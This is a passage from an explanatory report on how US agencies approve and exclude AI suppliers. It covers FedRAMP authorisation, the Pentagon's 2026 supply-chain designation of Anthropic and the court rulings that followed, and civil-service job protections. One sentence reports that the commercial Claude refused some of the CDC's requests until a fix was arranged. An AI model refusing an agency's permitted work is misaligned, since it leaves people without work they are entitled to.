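2. It documents how it meets a long list of security controls, on matters such as encryption and staff access. There are 323 for a moderate-risk service and 410 for a high-risk one.
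3. An independent assessor tests the service.
4. A senior official at the sponsoring agency signs an authority to operate, which formally accepts the remaining risk.
5. FedRAMP staff review the file and list the service for other agencies.
6. The company keeps checking for flaws and reports on them every month.

Every other agency that wants the service has to sign its own authority to operate. The law requires the agency to presume that the FedRAMP assessment is adequate, but the assessment can't cover every way an agency might use the service. If the Department of Veterans Affairs connects a summariser to medical records, its officials have to check who can open those records and where the summaries go.

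Before 2025 the whole route often took a year or more. In 2025 GSA reported that the wait for FedRAMP's final review had fallen from over a year to about five weeks. That figure excludes the company's preparation and each agency's own approval, which can add months. At the doubling time assumed earlier, AI time horizons grow by only about a quarter in five weeks. GSA also launched FedRAMP 20x, a route that needs no sponsor and relies more on automated checks, and it gave AI chat services priority.

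Well-known AI services had cleared the traditional process before these changes could have helped them much:

| Service | Approved for | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models on Microsoft's government cloud | FedRAMP High | August 2024 |
| Gemini in Google Workspace | FedRAMP High | March 2025 |
| Claude, through partners' clouds | FedRAMP High and the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5 | June 2025 |

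FedRAMP High is FedRAMP's top level for unclassified data. Its requirements cover how a service protects that data and barely address which requests a model will refuse. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners arranged a fix. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's later lawsuit, describes the episode.

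Classified work requires further checks. A Pentagon security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers also test each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations.

### Two laws for excluding a supplier

Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic: section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which dates from 2010, and section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 act on supply-chain security.

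| | 2010 law | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Defense Secretary | Head of any executive agency |
| The risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| What it protects | National security systems | Agencies' information technology more widely |
| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available | The same |
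| Notice to the supplier | None set by the statute | Notice and 30 days to respond, with an exception for urgent cases |
| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Under both laws, the department also has to notify Congress.

Neither law lets a secretary ban all business with a company. Suppose a defence contractor is building a satellite-control system for the Pentagon. Under the 2010 law, Hegseth could stop it from hiring Anthropic as a subcontractor on that system. But the contractor's programmers could still use Claude under an ordinary licence to write the software, and the contractor could use Claude in its work for a bank. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department accepted these limits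 in court but added that the Pentagon could use other means to restrict programming with Claude.

The exclusion under the 2018 law keeps Claude out of contractors' Pentagon work more broadly. Companies may go further than the law requires, because checking every use of Claude costs money and a mistake could lose them a contract. After the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, an article by lawyers in Law360, advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely.

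### From negotiation to ban

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for them were looser than its public policy and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. The terms still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude for GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to allow it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Starting in December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered staff to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

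At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

In a social media post 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and wrote that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

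Michael then wrote a four-page risk memo on Monday, March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determinations the next day. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the notices, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." They didn't reach a deal, and on March 9 Anthropic sued in California over the 2010 law and in Washington over the 2018 law.

### What each side argued

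The government argued that elected leaders and the officials they appoint must control military operations. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post that the military needs full access to any Anthropic model in its sensitive systems (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Michael said Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December that the Pentagon call them in real time to request exceptions to the limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Michael thought this meant the company might disable its software. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argued that a supplier's power to withhold technology is an operational risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage (AFPI).

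Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address, so "lawful" was too weak a limit. It couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model after delivery. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company didn't object to the operation in question, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

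That offer weakens the case for a formal designation, since the Pentagon could have stopped buying from Anthropic without calling it a security risk. The government's best answer, which Michael's memo didn't give, is that Claude also reaches the military inside other companies' products, so ending the Pentagon's own contract wouldn't have removed it.

### Security staff and appointees

Security officials had repeatedly approved Anthropic while its terms included the two limits. The Pentagon's records contain no supply-chain concern about the company before March 2. The vetting for Anthropic's clearance had taken 18 months, but Hegseth signed its exclusion seven days after issuing his ultimatum.

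Pentagon rules for the 2010 law require the under secretary for intelligence to provide a risk assessment. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. He said a reorganisation had given his office responsibility for AI risks. The under secretary for acquisition and the chief information officer formally recommended the designation and attached his memo. Career staff may have advised them, but nothing in the public record shows that a career security officer concluded that Anthropic was a threat.

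The government also changed its account of the danger. On March 17 Michael told the California court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later, after Anthropic had explained that it couldn't do this, he wrote only about the risk from future versions of Claude.

### How quickly agencies removed Claude

Civilian agencies responded to the president's post within hours or days.

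| Agency | Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|---|
| GSA | February 27 | Suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its shared AI platform |
| Office of Personnel Management | February 27 | Blocked access to Claude |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | February 28 | Refused a request to authorise a Claude model |
| Veterans Affairs | March 3 | Suspended access until further guidance |
| Treasury | By March 6 | Had removed Anthropic's models |
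| Pentagon | March 5 | Gave its offices 180 days, until about September 1 |

The nuclear regulator's refusal shows how an order from the president can decide a security approval that would normally depend on a technical review.

Removal was much slower at the Pentagon, where contractors had built Claude into their systems. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported on September 25 that the ruling let the department "continue to remove" Claude. This suggests the work was still unfinished more than three weeks after the deadline.

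According to April news reports cited in the California case, NASA and the National Security Agency were starting to use Anthropic's new Mythos model. NASA had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's services weeks earlier. The National Security Agency belongs to the Defense Department, so if the reports are right, part of the department adopted a new Anthropic model while the exclusion was in force.

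### Two courts, two answers

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | District court, California | Suspended the 2010-law designation, the contractor ban and the government-wide order |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law |
| August 27 | District court, California | Ruled against all three measures and granted a permanent injunction |
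| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She read the 2010 law as covering covert sabotage by an adversary, not an open argument over contract terms. Hegseth had also stated that no less intrusive measures were available, but he hadn't discussed any. The government conceded that no statute allowed the ban on contractors' commercial dealings with Anthropic. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also stressed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

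The appeals judges in Washington put more weight on the military's needs. When they refused in April to suspend the exclusion, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war, MeriTalk reported.

In the September ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes him as saying the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever. Katsas added that any failure to give advance notice was harmless, because Anthropic later saw the evidence and replied,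 and Hegseth refused on June 3 to change his decision.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside words like "sabotage", so she thought it covered only subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that, under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

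Both courts can be right about the statutes, because the definitions differ. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Their findings on free speech are much harder to reconcile. Lin found that Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the punishment, while Katsas found that the Pentagon acted because the company refused a contract term.

There is good evidence for each view. Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing a contract, and Hegseth's ultimatum was about the contract term. But Anthropic had held its two limits for just as long. Michael's memo also said the risk had grown because the company was using the talks for public relations and behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". That passage directly supports Lin's conclusion, at least for the designation she reviewed.

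### Where the dispute stands

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court hadn't announced a decision by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would grant the rehearing. Morse bases this prediction on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive.

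In early December 2026 the Pentagon could therefore still keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors did for it. Civilian agencies were free to buy Anthropic's products, and GSA had agreed on new prices with the company in October. Hegseth showed no sign of changing his mind. When the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June, he wrote that events kept proving the Pentagon right to have removed the company "forever", according to Rozenshtein.

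### What exclusion changed

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company to raise concerns. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

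These figures come from Anthropic, which was seeking an injunction, and they mostly describe losses it feared. The broadest measures applied for only 27 days before Lin suspended them. The government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen since then. Lin replied that her injunction had protected the company, so its success didn't show that the measures were harmless.

The exclusion that survived is much narrower. Anthropic's main Pentagon agreement was capped at $200 million over two years, averaging $100 million a year, or about 1% of the company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025. Lost sales through defence contractors would add to the loss, but there is no public figure for them.

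There is no public evidence that Anthropic has dropped either of its two limits. It gave up most of its other restrictions in ordinary negotiations, before anyone threatened it, so the Pentagon gained more from negotiating with the company than from excluding it.

The effect on competitors is harder to measure. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban, with what it and the Pentagon described as a "safety layer". In a leaked memo, Amodei called this "safety theater". Hegseth had demanded the "any lawful use" term from every supplier in January, so a company that accepted it may have done so just to win the contract. But after February 27 each of them also knew what could happen to a supplier that refused. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment.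 *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, one of those associations, argues that the September ruling increased uncertainty for contractors.

Exclusion was a stronger power than any contract clause. Companies got GSA to narrow its March draft, and could have declined to sell if it hadn't. Anthropic couldn't avoid the designation by refusing to sell, and the designation also affected its business with other contractors. The courts have so far stopped the government from turning an exclusion into a boycott or a government-wide punishment for criticism. But under the September ruling, a department can still exclude a supplier that openly insists on limits, even if nobody suspects it of intending harm.

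## Who can overrule these officials, and what staff losses do

Hegseth excluded Anthropic without dismissing any of the security staff who had approved it or changing the rules they worked under. Political leaders, Congress and the courts have several other ways to overrule a career official's decision, and those that take the least effort are usually difficult for outsiders to see.

### Seven ways to displace a decision

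| Method | Who uses it | What it costs them | How visible it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to staff | Appointee | A conversation, and the risk of a leak | Low |
| Taking the decision at a higher level | Appointee | Their own time, and blame for the result | High if they sign a document, low if they only hold a file |
| Rewriting the rule | Agency leaders or the White House | Often months of drafting, comments and lawsuits | High |
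| Dismissal | President or agency head | Lost experience, and sometimes a lawsuit | High for a commissioner, low for a licensing officer |
| Budget cuts | Congress | Votes in both chambers, and damage to the office's other work | High in total, low for any one decision |
| Congressional disclosure | Senior committee members | Staff time and a quarrel with the agency | High, but after the event |
| Court review | Affected company or person | Legal fees, delay and strained relations with the office | High |

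An applicant who hears nothing can't tell whether an officer is still reading the file or an appointee has told the officer to stop. An appointee who takes over a decision openly leaves a clearer record. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic went out without interagency review, but he had signed it, so members of Congress knew whom to question.

A new rule lasts longer than an instruction because it binds officials who arrive later. Issuing a rule usually takes months, although BIS put the remote-access rule written outside the bureau into force within days. Congress can also attach a rider to a spending law to stop an agency from spending money on a named activity, which is more precise than cutting the agency's whole budget.

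Demands for disclosure may make an appointee more careful next time, but they don't by themselves reverse a decision or advance a pending application. In the July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, for example, Warren gave BIS two weeks to report how many employees had left since January 2025 and whether Kessler was personally reviewing applications.

A court can reverse an office's decision, but the process is slow. The D.C. Circuit ruled 200 days after Anthropic filed its lawsuits. At the rate assumed earlier, AI time horizons would grow about 3.5-fold in that time. Even when a company wins, the court often sends the matter back to the same office for a new decision.

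### How courts read an agency's powers

For 40 years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they can still find the agency's view persuasive. If Congress clearly left a choice to the agency, judges check that the agency stayed within the limits Congress set and gave good reasons for its choice.

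Before 2024, FERC could have claimed that connecting a data centre to the grid is part of interstate transmission, and a court could have upheld that claim as one reasonable reading of the Federal Power Act. Since *Loper Bright*, FERC would have to convince the judges that its reading is the best one. That may help explain why FERC declined to write a single national rule. *Loper Bright* matters less for export licences, because the ruling relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, and Congress exempted export control decisions from that law's provisions on court review.

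### Job protection for career officials

Once a career official has finished probation, an agency can normally dismiss them only for reasons such as poor performance or misconduct, and the official can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. On June 3, 2026, President Trump signed an order that removed most of this protection from about 8,000 high-ranking civil servants. The government can now fire them for any reason, as Hsu (2026) reported in *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers*.

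The order put their posts in a new category, Schedule Policy/Career. Trump had created a similar one, Schedule F, in 2020, and President Biden cancelled it. The amended order published by the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the civil service, targets career staff who "exercise significant discretion in formulating and implementing" policy. A director who approves chip licences could fit that description. According to *Trump strips civil-service protections from thousands of feds* (Wagner, 2026), the posts include some at the Defense and State departments. Both departments review export licences.

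The 8,000 posts make up less than half a percent of the federal workforce, but OPM had earlier estimated that about 50,000 could qualify. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, told reporters that the change was "very much about accountability", MeriTalk reported. The staff don't have to support the president personally, but they can be dismissed for failing to carry out the administration's policies faithfully. Officials who object to an instruction they think is unwise therefore take a greater risk, even if nobody is ever fired.

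The new category depends on a rule that OPM completed in February 2026 and on the June order. A federal employees' union sued over the plan in January 2025. In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman ruled in a separate case that "Article II" firings, which rely on the president's constitutional power, violate civil service law and the separation of powers (Wagner 2026, *Judge*). His ruling doesn't settle whether Schedule Policy/Career is lawful, because the administration bases the category on an exception in civil service law for policy posts.

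Newer employees have less protection. Since 2025, an agency has had to certify that keeping a probationary employee serves the public interest, or the employee loses the job. According to Legis1, OPM finalised a rule in August 2026 that lets it decide probationary employees' appeals itself, on limited grounds. Probation usually lasts one or two years, so an office that has just hired its first AI engineers is especially at risk of losing them.

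The administration has also been adding political appointees. *Trump quietly hired political appointees under a new job classification* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a good-government group's findings on hiring under another new category, Schedule G.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The law that set up the FTC allowed the president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump cited none of these reasons when he dismissed the Democratic members, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

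On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this limit on removal is unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, and that the president must be able to remove FTC members because the agency uses that power when it writes binding rules, judges cases itself and sues companies. The Court overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the limit.

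The ruling confirmed what had already happened at the FTC, where only two commissioners remained in June. The law still bars a party from holding more than three of the five seats, but a president can leave the others empty. A commissioner who wants to sue over an AI deal the White House supports now risks dismissal.

The Court didn't rule on FERC, whose members have similar protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes such provisions as "on precarious legal footing". FERC declined to adopt the energy secretary's national rule 11 days before the Court's decision. Its commissioners can no longer be confident of keeping their jobs if they resist the administration again.

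Two former FERC chairs, Neil Chatterjee and Richard Glick, told Utility Dive that they expected little change soon, partly because the commission's June orders on large loads were unanimous. They worried more that, in the longer term, a commissioner might avoid writing a strong dissent for fear of attracting the White House's attention, and that good candidates might turn down a job they could lose at any time. Another former chair, writing in Notice & Comment, thought removing the other party's commissioners could become normal whenever the presidency changes hands.

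Dismissals can also delay decisions that a president wants made quickly. FERC needs three members to issue major orders, and vacancies left it with fewer for about six months in 2017. If that happened again, grid operators would have to wait for a ruling on their plans for data centres.

The Court left some protections in place. That same day, it upheld limits on removing governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. It didn't decide whether Congress can protect lower-ranking officers, and older precedents still support job security for ordinary civil servants. But Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the ruling's language was "exceptionally broad" and could give the president direct control over virtually all federal employees.

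### How many people left

GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026), published in June, covers 11 agencies with health or safety missions and 12 of their larger units. GAO picked the agencies deliberately rather than at random, so the results don't represent the whole government. It used OPM's personnel data for 2025 and divided departures by the average of the headcounts at the start and end of the year.

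About 268,000 of 1.8 million employees (15%) left. Nearly 79% of the departures counted as voluntary, but these included retirements and a scheme that gave employees a period of paid leave if they agreed to resign, so some who left "voluntarily" may have been under pressure.

These five agencies have roles in export licensing, air pollution, energy or buying AI:

| Agency | Staff, end of 2024 | Staff, end of 2025 | Net change | Departures as a share of average staff |
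|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | 48,804 | 42,084 | −14% | 21% |
| Defense | 778,188 | 707,378 | −9% | 14% |
| Energy | 17,607 | 14,955 | −15% | 19% |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 16,990 | 14,661 | −14% | 22% |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 2,955 | 2,646 | −10% | 17% |

The last two columns differ because agencies also hired people. The Commerce Department lost 9,521 employees but shrank by 6,720, so about 2,800 joined. Warren wrote in her letter, citing this report, that the department had "lost roughly 20% of its staff", but that figure matches the departure rate, and the net loss was about 14%. GAO didn't give separate figures for BIS, and the FTC, FERC and GSA weren't in its sample.

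A second June report, GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), covers all the major agencies. Nearly 378,000 people left them in 2025 and about 127,000 joined, about one for every three who left. OPM shrank by 35% between December 2024 and March 2026, according to MeriTalk, and 57% of those who left had at least 11 years of service. OPM had therefore lost many experienced staff by the time it took on appeals from probationary employees.

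There is less evidence about AI specialists. The Biden White House reported in 2024 that agencies had hired more than 200 of them in a recruitment drive. In March 2025 GSA closed 18F, a team of technologists that helped other agencies build and buy software. That December OPM announced a programme to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms. Federal science agencies lost nearly 118,000 employees between September 2024 and February 2026, according to a figure published alongside *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry* (Wagner, 2026). But that total also includes staff who aren't scientists or engineers, and none of these figures shows the net change in AI expertise.

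### Longer waits and less enforcement

Losing staff doesn't always weaken an office's hold over a company. The effect depends on what happens if officials do nothing.

If the company needs permission, it has to wait. Suppose an office receives 100 applications a month and can process 100. If it loses a fifth of its capacity, it processes 80, and the backlog grows by 20 a month. After a year, 240 applications are waiting, which is three months' work for the remaining staff. The weakened office delays every applicant, including those it would have approved.

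If a company can go ahead until officials stop it, fewer staff means less enforcement. An antitrust office with too few lawyers, for example, has to leave more deals unchallenged.

One process can contain both kinds of default. Staff losses at BIS delay export licences. But if the Energy Department has too few reviewers to answer BIS in time, its silence counts as having no objection, even if it would have raised concerns.

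Staff cuts at an air-permit office can put developers that obey the rules at a disadvantage. They may wait longer for a permit, while a developer that starts its turbines without one benefits from the shortage because fewer officials are available to find the violation and act on it.

Shortages also give more power to whoever decides which applications staff handle first. Moving an application to the front of a year-long queue can be worth a great deal to the applicant, but it makes little difference when an office can process everything promptly. Some strong powers take hardly any staff to use. A secretary can still sign an is-informed letter in an afternoon, but may have fewer experts to check whether the threat is real.

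### Who should make these choices?

Supporters of presidential control argue that voters can remove a president but not a career official or an independent commissioner. In *Slaughter*, Roberts wrote that when officials use power badly, people should know whom to blame. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which backed the president's position, cites the Consumer Product Safety Commission's four-year case against Leachco, a small Oklahoma company. After an administrative judge sided with Leachco, the commission cancelled the ruling so that other companies couldn't rely on it, then dropped the case.

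Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, doubted that independent commissions were ever run by neutral experts. William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case, seems to have got his job mainly through loyalty to the Republican Party and possibly through ties to the lumber industry, which the FTC had investigated.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that Congress wanted some decisions to depend on expertise and law rather than on who is in the president's favour. Fixed terms and members from both parties made it harder for a president to use an agency to reward friends or punish critics. These safeguards become much weaker if the president can fire commissioners at will. She also argued that companies had planned their investments around the stability the safeguards provided.

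Much of this disagreement depends on the kind of decision. The case for political control is strongest for general policy, such as whether China should be able to buy a certain class of chip, because that involves trade, security and foreign relations, and a licensing officer has no special right to settle it. When officials apply the policy to one company, stable procedure matters most, because an appointee who can delay one firm's licence and speed up another's can reward a friend without announcing any policy for voters to judge. But procedure doesn't guarantee good decisions. A state air official, not a politician, granted xAI its turbine exemption.

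### How Britain divides the work

In the UK, permanent civil servants advise, and ministers decide and answer to Parliament for the result. Officials make most routine decisions in the minister's name, a practice the courts accepted in *Carltona* (1943). A minister who disagrees with an official's advice can usually decide differently. The official carries out the decision and stays in the job when the government changes. A new prime minister brings in ministers and a small group of special advisers, whereas a US president fills about 4,000 posts.

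Some British procedures make it more visible when a minister overrules officials. If a department's most senior official thinks a spending plan is improper or poor value for money, they can ask the minister for a written direction. The official must obey the direction, but the department normally publishes it.

Planning appeals leave a similar record. In July 2024 Angela Rayner, then the minister responsible for planning, took over two appeals about proposed data centres in Buckinghamshire and Hertfordshire. In such cases, an independent inspector examines the evidence and writes a recommendation. The minister can reject the recommendation but has to give reasons, and the public can read both.

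The British system still allows hidden pressure. Written directions mainly concern spending, and most advice to ministers stays confidential. Ministers can also influence a regulator through appointments, as critics suspected when the government chose a new interim chair for the CMA. Even so, a similar rule for US export licences would require an appointee who overruled the licensing staff to say so in writing. The appointee would keep the power to decide, and Congress wouldn't have to rely on leaks to learn who had used it.
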